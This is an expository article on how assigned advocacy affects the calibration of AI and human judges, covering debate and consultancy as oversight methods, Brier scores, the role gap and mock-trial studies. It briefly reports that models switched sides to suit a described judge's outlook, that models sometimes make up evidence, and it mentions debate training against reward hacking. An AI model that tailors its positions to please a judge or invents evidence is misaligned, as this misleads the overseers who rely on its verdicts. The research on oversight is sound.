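# Assigned advocacy roles and the calibration of AI judges

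## Advocates, judges and calibrated verdicts

Language models are often prompted to argue one side of a question, and a model, sometimes the same one, then gives a verdict with a probability attached. Researchers working on assigned advocacy study how the assignment affects that probability. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) contains a typical prompt. It tells a model, the "Sender", to argue for a claim on a controversial issue, with the goal of making a "Receiver" believe it. Before writing each argument, the Sender has to consider its own current opinion on the issue. Suppose the researchers had asked at that point for the probability that the claim is true, and the Sender had answered 0.85. That number may partly reflect what the model knows about the claim and partly its assignment to argue for it.

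An *assigned advocacy role* is an instruction to argue for a given answer, whatever the arguer believes. The *advocate* is the person or model that argues the assigned side. The *judge* is the person or model that gives the *verdict*, meaning the final answer and its stated probability. In the example, one model is both advocate and judge. Many systems split the two jobs, and a finding about one arrangement does not necessarily hold for another, because arguing for a claim may change the arguer's own view of it, while a separate judge can be swayed only by what it hears.

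### Who gives the verdict

Advocates that give their own verdict appear mostly in group discussions among models. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), each agent's prompt stated a belief and its strength and told the agent to defend its beliefs in the discussion. Each agent then picked the best of four answers. Some group methods are also called "debate", although the models discuss a problem in rounds and then vote, often without assigned sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes such methods from debate before a judge. Here, too, *debate* means only a procedure in which two advocates argue opposite answers before a judge.

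In *consultancy*, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer, and a separate judge may ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran it with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The consultant had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The consultant was randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer to a question about the story, and the judge asked questions until ready to commit to a probability. The researchers meant this as a worst case of the usual training of models on human ratings, in which people grade a system that may know more than they do and may not be candid about it.

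In their debates, a second expert defended the other answer. Both experts wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns, and the judge updated a probability on every turn. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger AI systems, and the design has since varied a good deal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Their judges, who were people in some experiments and weaker models in others, chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate. A judge choosing between two answers should give the preferred one a probability of at least one half, but this scale runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 50 need not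 mean an even chance.

Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the model under training and a critic argue before a weaker model, whose decisions shape what the stronger model learns. Some debates assign no roles. Elasky and colleagues let a proposer defend its own solution and the critic agree or disagree with it. They object that assigned sides can make consultancy look artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never endorse.

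Outside this line of work, advocates appear in panels of models that grade other models' answers. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, assign advocates to each of two candidate answers and want them to be persuasive rather than impartial. A judge model scores the arguments, and a jury of models reads the transcript and votes. Kumar (2025), in *CourtEval*, has a grader score an answer, read arguments from a critic and a defender, and then score the answer again. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes other panels, including one with a devil's advocate. These systems typically return a score or a preference. Good agreement between those scores and human ratings doesn't show whether a probability stated by the same panel could be trusted.

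Simulated courts have the same limitation. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stages criminal trials with a prosecutor, a defence attorney and a judge who passes sentence. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for civil suits. Neither judge has to say how likely its findings of fact are to be correct.

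*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking claims about COVID-19, in which one counsel argues for the claim and another against it before three model judges. Its confidence score starts from the judges' level of agreement and their ratings of the case. The winning counsel's critique of its own performance can then raise the score by up to 0.30 or lower it by up to 0.15, so the final score is not solely the judges' assessment.

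### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy measures how often the chosen answer is right and ignores the probability assigned to it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as forecasters, gives an example. An event has a true probability of 0.6, which Alice puts at 0.6 and Bob at 1. Both predict that it will happen, so both can expect to be right 60 per cent of the time, even though Bob's certainty is unjustified.

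*Calibration* is the agreement between a judge's stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and the same holds for every other value. Calibration is a property of many verdicts together, so a single verdict of 0.7 cannot be well or badly calibrated.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, because calibration does not require *discrimination*, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. If 40 per cent of the claims in a set are true, a judge who knows this can be calibrated by answering 0.4 every time, without telling any true claim from a false one. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) makes this point about statistical classifiers.

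The most common measure that responds to both qualities comes from meteorology. In 1950 the question of how to grade weather forecasts had been in dispute for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took it up. The *Brier score* in its usual modern form is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

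Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Here are two invented judges with the same five claims before them.

| Claim | Outcome | Judge A states | Squared error | Judge B states | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | true | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.97 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | false | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| 4 | false | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
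| 5 | false | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | | | 0.148 | | 0.183 |

Both judges rank the claims in the same order, and with a threshold of 0.5, both are right on four out of five. Judge B is closer to the truth on four claims but scores worse overall, because one confident mistake has a squared error of 0.9. A judge that gave every claim 0.5 would score 0.25, and one that gave every claim 0.4, the share of true claims in this set, would score 0.24.

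The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a chance q of being true and the judge states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The judge can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Alice's expected score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and Bob's is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Michael and colleagues also used one, a logarithmic rule that awarded leaderboard points. A judge's score rose with the probability given to the correct answer, while a debater's rose with the probability the judge gave to the *debater's* answer, true or not. A model that argues and then gives the verdict has to switch from the debater's aim to the judge's while its own argument is still in its context.

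Over many forecasts the Brier score splits into three parts, as Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, so a low value is good. It is the average squared gap between each probability the judge stated and the share of claims given that probability that were true. Resolution measures how far those shares differ from the overall share of true claims, and captures discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the set of claims. For the judge who always says 0.4, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the whole score of 0.24 is uncertainty (0.4 × 0.6). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this split for people distinguishing blast cells from other cells. Half the cells were blast cells throughout, so uncertainty was the same for everyone, and the comparison could use reliability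 and resolution alone.

### Overconfidence, calibration plots and log odds

A *calibration plot* shows errors that a single score does not. To draw one, a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin becomes a point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that came true on the vertical axis. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the claims in that bin came true less often than the judge predicted.

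*Overconfidence* means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. On a plot of how often claims are true against the probability the judge gave them, it produces a line flatter than the diagonal, too high on the left and too low on the right. Some plots show only the judge's confidence in the preferred answer, from 0.5 upwards, and on these an overconfident judge's line is always below the diagonal. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence at the top of the range in every condition they tested. In their debates between people, judges who gave an answer a probability of 95 per cent or more were right 88 per cent of the time. A judge who consistently leans towards "true" produces a line that is below the diagonal along its whole length on the first kind of plot. An assigned role could cause either fault. Shrinking every probability towards 0.5 would help with overconfidence but would not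 remove a lean.

The *expected calibration error* summarises the plot in one number, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. A judge that avoids confident verdicts can have a misleadingly low error. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities from all turns, debates between AI systems had the lowest error of their four conditions, and they attributed this to the many judgments between 50 and 60 per cent.

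A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be less accurate overall than a rival. Yang and colleagues compared language models with the prices of a prediction market on 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025. The market had a Brier score of 0.187 and a calibration error of 0.069. The model Llama-4-Scout scored 0.219 and 0.060, so it was slightly better calibrated but clearly the worse forecaster. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, which tested more than ten ways of estimating whether a model's answer is correct. The methods that best separated right answers from wrong ones were not the best calibrated. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore miss a decline in the other.

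Probability is an awkward scale for measuring how far an argument has moved a judge. The *log odds* of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore slightly larger in log odds than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, although it is much smaller in probability.

Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. Say a judge starts at a probability of 0.5 and learns of a document that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. That adds 1.39 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 0.8. A second, independent document of the same strength would add another 1.39 and raise it to 0.94. But if an advocate only describes the first document again in new words, the right answer is still 0.8, and a judge who adds the 1.39 twice becomes overconfident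 without hearing anything false. This is a practical danger with AI advocates. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran with GPT-4, 35 per cent of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent in debates between people.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Legal systems differ in who gathers the evidence. In an *adversarial procedure*, the opposing parties define the dispute, investigate the facts and present them, while the judge stays passive and enforces the rules. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the court directs the search for evidence and shapes the case. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to complaints in online communities. They place the United States and the United Kingdom on the adversarial side and Germany and France on the inquisitorial side, but add that every real system mixes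 the two.

The simulated courts also mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Zhang and colleagues built a prosecutor and a defense attorney that argue opposing sides, but their judge also forms its own investigation strategy and may question the defendant. In the civil trials of Chen and colleagues, the judge identifies the disputed issues and can inquire further when a key fact remains unclear. AI debate is more adversarial, although judges in some versions may question the debaters.

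Michael and colleagues acknowledge that critics fault adversarial trials because the more skilful advocate gains an edge, prosecutors often have more resources than the defence, and each side can surprise the other with hidden evidence. They think AI can avoid some of these problems, since the same model can argue both sides with the same access to information. They leave open whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

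An AI could instead take the place of the neutral magistrate, who investigates with no interest except the truth. They reply that such a system "would need to be directly incentivized to seek truth", and that nobody yet knows how to supply this incentive. Debate is supposed to supply it indirectly, by giving each advocate an opponent who gains from exposing its errors. This objection is about training and doesn't rule out that an existing model might conduct a fair inquiry. Zhang and colleagues instruct their judge to be neutral and to investigate the truth fully. That instruction is no evidence that the judge's findings will be true, so someone would still have to check them against known answers.

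A weakness of debate is that the incentive it gives advocates is only as good as the judge they are trying to convince. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge who cannot follow a dispute will at least report uncertainty instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. That requires good calibration at high confidence, where their own judges fell short.

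## When a verdict counts as distorted by a role

Calling a verdict distorted requires a standard for what it should have been, and Bayes' rule gives one. The odds on a claim after hearing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### What an assigned side is worth as evidence

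Suppose a researcher tosses a coin and has an advocate argue for a claim on heads and against it on tails. Heads comes up half the time whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the odds stay where they were. A judge who knows only which side the advocate drew has learned nothing about the claim. Neither has an advocate who has drawn a side and not yet written a word. (Which starting probability suits a judge who knows that exactly one of two assigned answers is correct is a question about base rates.)

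An argument can be evidence, because its quality may depend on the truth. If advocates make a strong case for 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones, a strong case doubles the odds that a claim is true and should raise a judge's probability from 0.30 to 0.46. A weak case should lower it from 0.30 to 0.125, because advocates make weak cases three times as often for false claims. If strong cases were equally common for true and false claims, a judge should give them no weight, however well they read.

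How far an argument should move a judge is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on who is arguing. In Experiment 4 of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when their assigned claim was true, while model persuaders did not.

### Arguing with and against one's own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, five times each, and took a model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

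All four were more persuasive on the side they believed, as measured by Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from wins and losses. Models acting as consultants had the same advantage. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

That reading is open to doubt. The questions had no correct answers, so researchers could not check whether the side a debater believed was true. The judge also had its own opinions, which nobody measured. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has. Every model, including the judge, would presumably answer no, so the debater defending "no" argues for a position that both it and the judge already hold. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side in an average of 84.5 per cent of its 24 verdicts on a question, whichever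 models were arguing. Much of the advantage could come from agreement between debater and judge rather than from better arguments.

A judge has little reason to treat a polished argument as a sign of sincerity. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat found the arguments against the model's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether this applies to models. People may differ from models here. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants*, human persuaders were no less successful overall when they argued against their own first answer.

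Features of a debate that are unrelated to the truth also affected verdicts. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The debaters' skill mattered too, as GPT-o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 per cent of simultaneous debates even though each model argued both sides of every question. If each question had been debated only once, the verdict would have depended partly on which side the stronger model was assigned.

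An advocate that picks its own side might reveal what it believes, but its choice can also reflect a guess about the audience. Carro and colleagues also let models choose their side after describing a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's earlier answer. The models often switched to the side that this judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when no judge was described. When a coin toss assigns the side, everyone knows that the side is no evidence of what the advocate believes.

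Models can also reveal their opinion by failing to argue their assigned side. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate assess political statements. The charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a fact-check report and assessed each of 30 statements five times. It stayed charitable in all 44 runs in which it rated the statement largely plausible or better, and in none of the 71 in which it rated the statement selectively distorted. A judge who noticed that it had dropped its role would have learned only what the judge could have read in the fact-check. The prompt also contained a rule that gave fact-checks priority. Mistral Large kept to the role more often (67 per cent of runs against 39), so the same failure to argue would be weaker evidence of its opinion.

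### Three favourable items out of ten

An advocate who says nothing false can still mislead by choosing which evidence to show. For example, a file might contain ten independent items of evidence. Each item has a 0.6 probability of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 0.4 probability if it is false, and otherwise counts against it. The judge has this information and starts with a prior of 0.30 that the claim is true. The advocate for the claim has read the whole file, may show up to three items, and shows three favourable ones.

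A judge who takes the items at face value reasons as if they had been drawn at random:

- The prior odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
- Each favourable item has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and three of them have 1.5³ = 3.375.
- The new odds are 0.429 × 3.375 = 1.446, a probability of 0.59.

But the advocate would have shown three favourable items whenever the file held at least three, so the judge has learned only that the file held at least three. The chance of at least three favourable items among ten is 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 1.19, which raises the odds that the claim is true to 0.508, a probability of 0.34.

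Now an opponent shows three unfavourable items. For the judge who takes everything at face value, the two ratios cancel (3.375 × 1/3.375 = 1). The judge who allows for selection knows that between three and seven items favour the claim, and the probability of that is 0.82 whether the claim is true or false. Both judges therefore return to 0.30.

For an evenly split file, 0.30 is also the right answer. If seven of the ten items favour the claim, a reader of the whole file would multiply the prior odds by 1.5⁴ and arrive at 0.68. If only three do, the reader would arrive at 0.08. In both cases the judge sees three items on each side and answers 0.30. If the file is more lopsided, one side has fewer than three items to show, and a judge who notices the shortfall can infer the exact count. With eight favourable items, for example, the opponent can show only two. A judge who allows for selection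 then arrives at 0.83, while one who takes the items at face value counts three against two and arrives at 0.39.

The table gives the expected Brier score for each arrangement, averaged over all possible files. Advocates with fewer than three suitable items show what they have.

| What the judge has | Judge takes items at face value | Judge allows for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 0.210 | 0.210 |
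| One advocate, for the claim | 0.279 | 0.200 |
| Two opposed advocates | 0.198 | 0.183 |
| The whole file | 0.151 | 0.151 |

A trusting judge who hears one advocate does worse than a judge who hears nobody. Adding an opposing advocate reverses that loss, but even the careful judge gets less than half of the improvement that seeing the whole file would bring.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make a similar allowance. They gave models recommendations from speakers who varied in how much they cared about the listener and how much they stood to earn. In these simple scenarios, models without extended reasoning formed opinions that correlated with an ideal listener's at more than 0.78. For reasoning models the correlation was lower, at 0.32 to 0.72. On transcripts of 300 sponsored adverts from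 YouTube, the correlation fell below 0.2, though a prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives raised it substantially.

Assigned advocacy is an easy case because a judge's prompt normally states who is arguing for what. But a long debate transcript resembles the adverts more than the simple scenarios. The correlations also don't rule out miscalibration, since a judge can rank speakers correctly by trustworthiness and still discount all of them too little.

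### What competition between advocates can repair

The careful judge's 0.34 depends on knowing that the advocate could show at most three items. Without that limit, an advocate with a fourth favourable item would have shown it. A judge who knew there was no limit would therefore conclude that only three of the ten items favour the claim, and would drop to 0.08. The same three items can justify a rise or a steep fall, depending on the rules the advocate followed in choosing them.

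Economists have studied this reasoning since the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the information they supply is verifiable. If the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want, competition between the parties may be unnecessary, because the decision maker will already hold a party's silence against it. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough.

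Sufficiently opposed interests are an exception, because the decision maker then needs to know less. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure in such games requires that some party want the facts known, whatever they are. Two advocates for opposite answers seem to meet this condition, because one of them gains from opening the file whichever answer it supports.

In Froeb and Kobayashi's even more optimistic model (*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, 1996), a jury that starts out biased and treats selected evidence as a random sample still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. The ten-item file gives a similar result without the limit of three. One side shows seven items, the other shows three, and a judge who simply counts them arrives at 0.68.

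AI debates usually limit how much each side can say. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of about 200 words, so an advocate with seven good points would fill the same space as one with three. Froeb and Kobayashi's result also concerns the jury's decision, which can be correct even when its probability estimate is far off. Neither theory covers an advocate that makes up evidence, as language models sometimes do.

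Treating both sides fairly does not guarantee a fair outcome. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) models two parties who search for evidence and a court that treats what they submit without bias. The outcome can still be biased if searching costs one party more, or if the distribution from which they draw evidence is asymmetric. Having one model argue both sides may equalise the search costs, but it can't help when a true claim happens to have left little evidence.

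### The role gap and what it costs

There is a simpler test when the advocate also gives the verdict. A model argues for a claim and states the probability *a* that the claim is true. In a separate run, it argues against the same claim and states the probability *b* that the claim is true. The *role gap* is g = a − b. One can put a lower limit on the harm without knowing whether the claim is true.

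Let q be the probability of the claim given everything known about it. Recall that the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and at best q(1 − q). Averaged over the two runs, the excess over this best score is

½[(a − q)² + (b − q)²]

Write m for the midpoint of the two forecasts, so that a = m + g/2 and b = m − g/2. On multiplying out, the cross terms cancel and the excess becomes

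(m − q)² + (g/2)²

The first part cannot be negative, so the mean Brier score exceeds the best attainable by at least (g/2)², whatever q is. A model that gives a probability of 0.70 after arguing for a claim and 0.40 after arguing against it has a gap of 0.30, so its mean score exceeds the best attainable by at least 0.0225. The excess is exactly 0.0225 if q is 0.55 and larger otherwise.

The same algebra holds if we replace q with the actual outcome, 0 or 1. Averaging the two forecasts therefore improves on their mean score by exactly (g/2)² on every claim, so arguing both sides and taking the midpoint is a precaution that takes little effort.

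A small gap does not show that a model is well calibrated. A model that reports 0.95 in both runs has a gap of zero but may still be very overconfident. Chance also creates gaps, since two runs with the same role seldom give identical numbers, so a researcher needs several runs per role to estimate how much of the difference the assignment caused. Over a set of claims, the average gap shows whether verdicts lean toward the assigned side, but it can hide large gaps because positive and negative ones cancel. The average squared gap avoids this cancellation and determines the minimum loss.

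### An experiment that isolates the role

The role gap alone does not show whether the model was swayed by playing a part or by reading a one-sided text that it had written. To separate these effects, an experiment can cross three roles (for, against and none) with two contexts. With no role, the model writes a neutral analysis of the same length as the arguments. In the "same conversation" context, the model writes its text and is then told, with the original instruction still in view, that the assignment is over and only accuracy now counts. In the "fresh conversation" context, a new copy of the model receives the question and the finished text, with a note that a coin toss chose the side.

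Invented averages show how to read the results:

| Context | Argued for | Argued against | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Fresh conversation | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Here the texts alone produce a gap of 0.08, and having argued adds 0.22. If anything, the writer's verdict should move less than a fresh reader's, because the writer may know what it left out. Both roles shifted the verdict (last column), arguing for the claim somewhat more than arguing against it.

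The fresh copy and the neutral essay serve as controls because a long context can change a model's answers by itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion with relevant facts shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in 72.7 per cent of cases. Comparing a model that has just written 600 words with one that has written nothing would mix the effect of the role with the effect of having written the text.

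*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) comes fairly close to the part of this design that varies the role. In each of 480 debates on human versus natural causation, one model argued from an assigned position and rated the issue from 0 to 6, with higher numbers favouring human causes. Before the debate, models with the human-cause position averaged 5.94, neutral ones 3.86 and natural-cause ones 2.59. Afterwards, the averages were 5.16, 4.58 and 3.89. The two opposed positions were therefore 3.35 points apart before the debate and 1.27 points apart after it.

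Under the Bayesian standard, the assigned position should not have changed the models' answers. But the models may have been answering in character, as their prompts seemed to require, so a verdict prompt has to tell the model to set its role aside. The neutral position was also assigned, so it cannot serve as a no-role baseline. The discussion partners had no assigned position, and their starting views varied by model, from 5.91 for GPT-6 Luna to 4.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so each model needs its own baseline.

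Researchers should use questions whose answers they know but the model is unsure of. Without known answers, they can measure the role gap but cannot tell whether arguing made the verdicts better or worse. If the questions are too easy, no role will affect the verdicts.

When a model abandons its assigned role, it is safer to keep the run under the side the coin assigned than to discard it. The charitable advocate that Dietrich tested gave up mainly on distorted statements. Discarding those runs would leave a "for" group made up mostly of plausible statements, and its probabilities would be higher for that reason alone.

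### Evidence found while arguing

A model told to defend a claim may recall a supporting fact that it would otherwise have missed, and it should then give the claim more credence. Some of the role gap may therefore be ordinary learning. This is hard to rule out for a single question, because nobody can tell from two probabilities whether the model recalled such a fact.

Whether a role distorts verdicts can be tested over many questions. A reasoner who expects to be more confident after writing an argument should already be more confident now. A Bayesian must therefore expect their changes in confidence to average out to zero, which is called the martingale property. Finding a good argument for a claim raises its probability, and searching for one without success lowers it.

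When an arguer searches the ten-item file for three items in favour, the search succeeds in 88 per cent of cases and the claim's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.34. In the other 12 per cent the search fails and the probability falls to 0.03 on average, so the overall average is still 0.30. But an arguer who takes its findings at face value will average 0.58 after arguing for the claim and 0.12 after arguing against it. This mean role gap of 0.46 is predictable from the coin toss alone.

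The careful arguer also has a positive gap in most cases. When the file holds between three and seven favourable items, which happens 82 per cent of the time, it gives 0.34 after arguing for the claim and 0.27 after arguing against it. Large negative gaps on the lopsided files bring the mean gap back to zero. Researchers should therefore look at the mean gap, because counting how often a model leans toward its assigned side would classify even a perfect Bayesian as distorted.

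He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a related test on models with no assigned side. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted the line

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀

For a Bayesian, β₁, the slope relating the change in a belief to its starting level, should be zero. When a single model reasoned step by step, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 settings, meaning that the higher a belief already was, the more it tended to rise. On forecasting questions, settings with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores.

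They also had two copies of a model debate from opposing positions. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero. This might be because opposition keeps beliefs from hardening, but the debate estimates were also much noisier, and on decisions about academic papers, 11 of 18 slopes were significantly positive.

For roles, the assigned side can replace the earlier belief in this equation, coded as +1 for the side in favor and −1 for the side against. The slope is then half the mean role gap. A clear positive slope would be hard to explain as learning. It could still reflect learning, though, because the martingale property holds relative to what the reasoner itself expects, and a model's starting probabilities may be systematically wrong. If they are too low across the whole set of questions, arguing either side could uncover evidence that rightly raises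 them, and arguing one side might uncover more of it than arguing the other.

If, on questions with known answers, a model's verdicts have better Brier scores after it argues a side than when it has no role, arguing gave the model useful information, even if it also made the verdicts lean toward the assigned side. The midpoint of the verdicts it gives after arguing each side would then keep some of that information and cancel any part of the lean that is equal in both directions.

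## People who argue a side and then predict the verdict

People who have argued for an assigned side tend to rate its chances higher than people who have argued against it. This shift in judgment toward an assigned side is called *role-induced bias*, and most of the evidence for it comes from mock trials and simulated lawsuits. In *The Adversarial Bias*, a review centred on American legal procedure, Simon (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role skews people's beliefs, motivations and emotions, as well as how they interpret evidence.

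The early experiments could not separate the effect of the role from self-interest. In 1993 Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave students the same file on an ambiguous personal injury case, made each of them plaintiff or defendant, and asked what a real judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', according to a comparison of laboratory studies in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). But the students were about to negotiate a settlement for real money, over a range of $10, while an accurate prediction earned at most $1. A plaintiff therefore had more to gain from believing the judge was generous than from predicting accurately.

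### A theft case and a paid prediction

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) removed the self-interest. They had 149 students in Bonn act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of Hans, whose employer accuses him of stealing €5,200 from the office safe. Only eight people could open the safe. A technician is "at least 95%" certain that he saw Hans hurry out of the accounts office at about 7.15 pm, a minute after someone last opened the safe, and Hans repaid a bank loan of €4,870 the next day. But at 8 pm a manager met Hans, by then in different clothes, at a school 45 to 50 minutes away.

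Every student read all the evidence and then spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading for the assigned side. Their role then ended, and the researchers offered them €5 for correctly predicting how real judges had decided, telling them that their pleading had no influence on the decision. Three of four judges at a German regional court had said they would convict Hans on this file. Among the prosecution interns, 64 per cent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of the defence interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the probability that Hans had taken the money at 66 per cent, and the defence interns put it at 50 per cent.

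The judges would have convicted, so the prosecution interns were right more often. No student made a prediction without first having a role, so the experiment can't show which group's predictions shifted, or whether both did.

A larger prize did not close the gap. In a second experiment, with 92 students, a correct prediction was worth €100, but the researchers paid only one student in ten, so the expected prize was €10. The students spent about 40 seconds on the prediction, up from 21 seconds for the prosecution and 28 for the defence, but 56 per cent of the prosecution interns still predicted a conviction, compared with 40 per cent of the defence interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the probability of guilt at 65 per cent and the defence interns put it at 55 per cent.

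The statistical support for the yes-or-no predictions is thin. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction and so halve the p value. The first experiment gave p = 0.039 and the second p = 0.07, but two-sided tests would give about 0.08 and 0.14. The second result became significant (p = 0.028, one-sided) only when they excluded seven students who predicted a different verdict from the one they would have given themselves. Excluding people because of their answers is risky when their role may have affected those answers.

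The stated probabilities are better evidence, because a probability registers shifts too small to change a prediction from "acquit" to "convict". The 16-point gap in the first experiment is about three and a half times its standard error, but the gap in the second is only about 1.6 standard errors.

All the students had the same file, so one probability was the best available answer for everyone, and the lower limit on how much a role gap raises the Brier score also applies to the group averages. A gap of 0.16 raises the mean score by at least 0.08² = 0.0064, and a gap of 0.10 by at least 0.0025. Differences between students with the same role raise it far more. The standard errors in the first experiment imply a standard deviation of about 28 points within each group, which adds about 0.079 to the score, some twelve times the minimum for the role gap. Averaging many people's answers would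 remove most of this scatter, but if they had all argued the same side, the average would still be biased toward that side.

### From probabilities to settlement offers

In a third experiment, with only 29 students, Engel and Glöckner studied how people use their biased estimates. After the pleading, the students learned that the other side wanted to settle. The prosecution wrote down the smallest fine it would accept and the defence the largest it would pay, measured in days of Hans's income. If the two amounts were compatible, the fine was the midpoint. Otherwise the judge decided, and a conviction would typically bring a fine of 100 days' income. Engel and Glöckner told the students in the instructions that an accurate prediction would help their own side.

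The prosecution interns demanded an average fine of 70 days, and the defence interns offered 18. Their average estimates of the probability of guilt were 65 and 49 per cent. If they had treated these as the chance of a conviction and written down the expected fine, they would have put 65 and 49 days. The difference in beliefs therefore explains perhaps 16 of the 52 days between the two sides.

Some of the large gap may be ordinary haggling, since exaggerating risks losing the deal but improves its terms. If the defence offers 80 days, a prosecutor who demands 50 gets 65, while one who demands 70 gets 75. Engel and Glöckner read the gap as a strong bias in choices because, in their view, exaggeration could only hurt the student's own side, but that doesn't account for the better terms.

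### Coherence shifts

To learn what happens in the students' minds, the researchers also had them rate the same kinds of evidence twice, on a scale from −500 to 500. The students first rated the evidence in unrelated stories, before they knew about the trial. In one story, a bystander was 95 per cent confident of having recognised a man bringing flowers to a colleague, and the students rated how likely this made it that the bystander was right. At the end, they rated the evidence again in Hans's case.

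| Role | Change in weight of incriminating evidence | Change in weight of exonerating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | +10 | −125 |
| Defence | −55 | −16 |

Each side gave less weight to the evidence that hurt its case, but little or no extra weight to the evidence that helped. Psychologists call such changes *coherence shifts*. Engel and Glöckner favour the theory that people faced with conflicting evidence settle on the story that fits most of it. Evidence that supports the story then looks stronger to them and evidence that contradicts it looks weaker, which makes the story harder to abandon.

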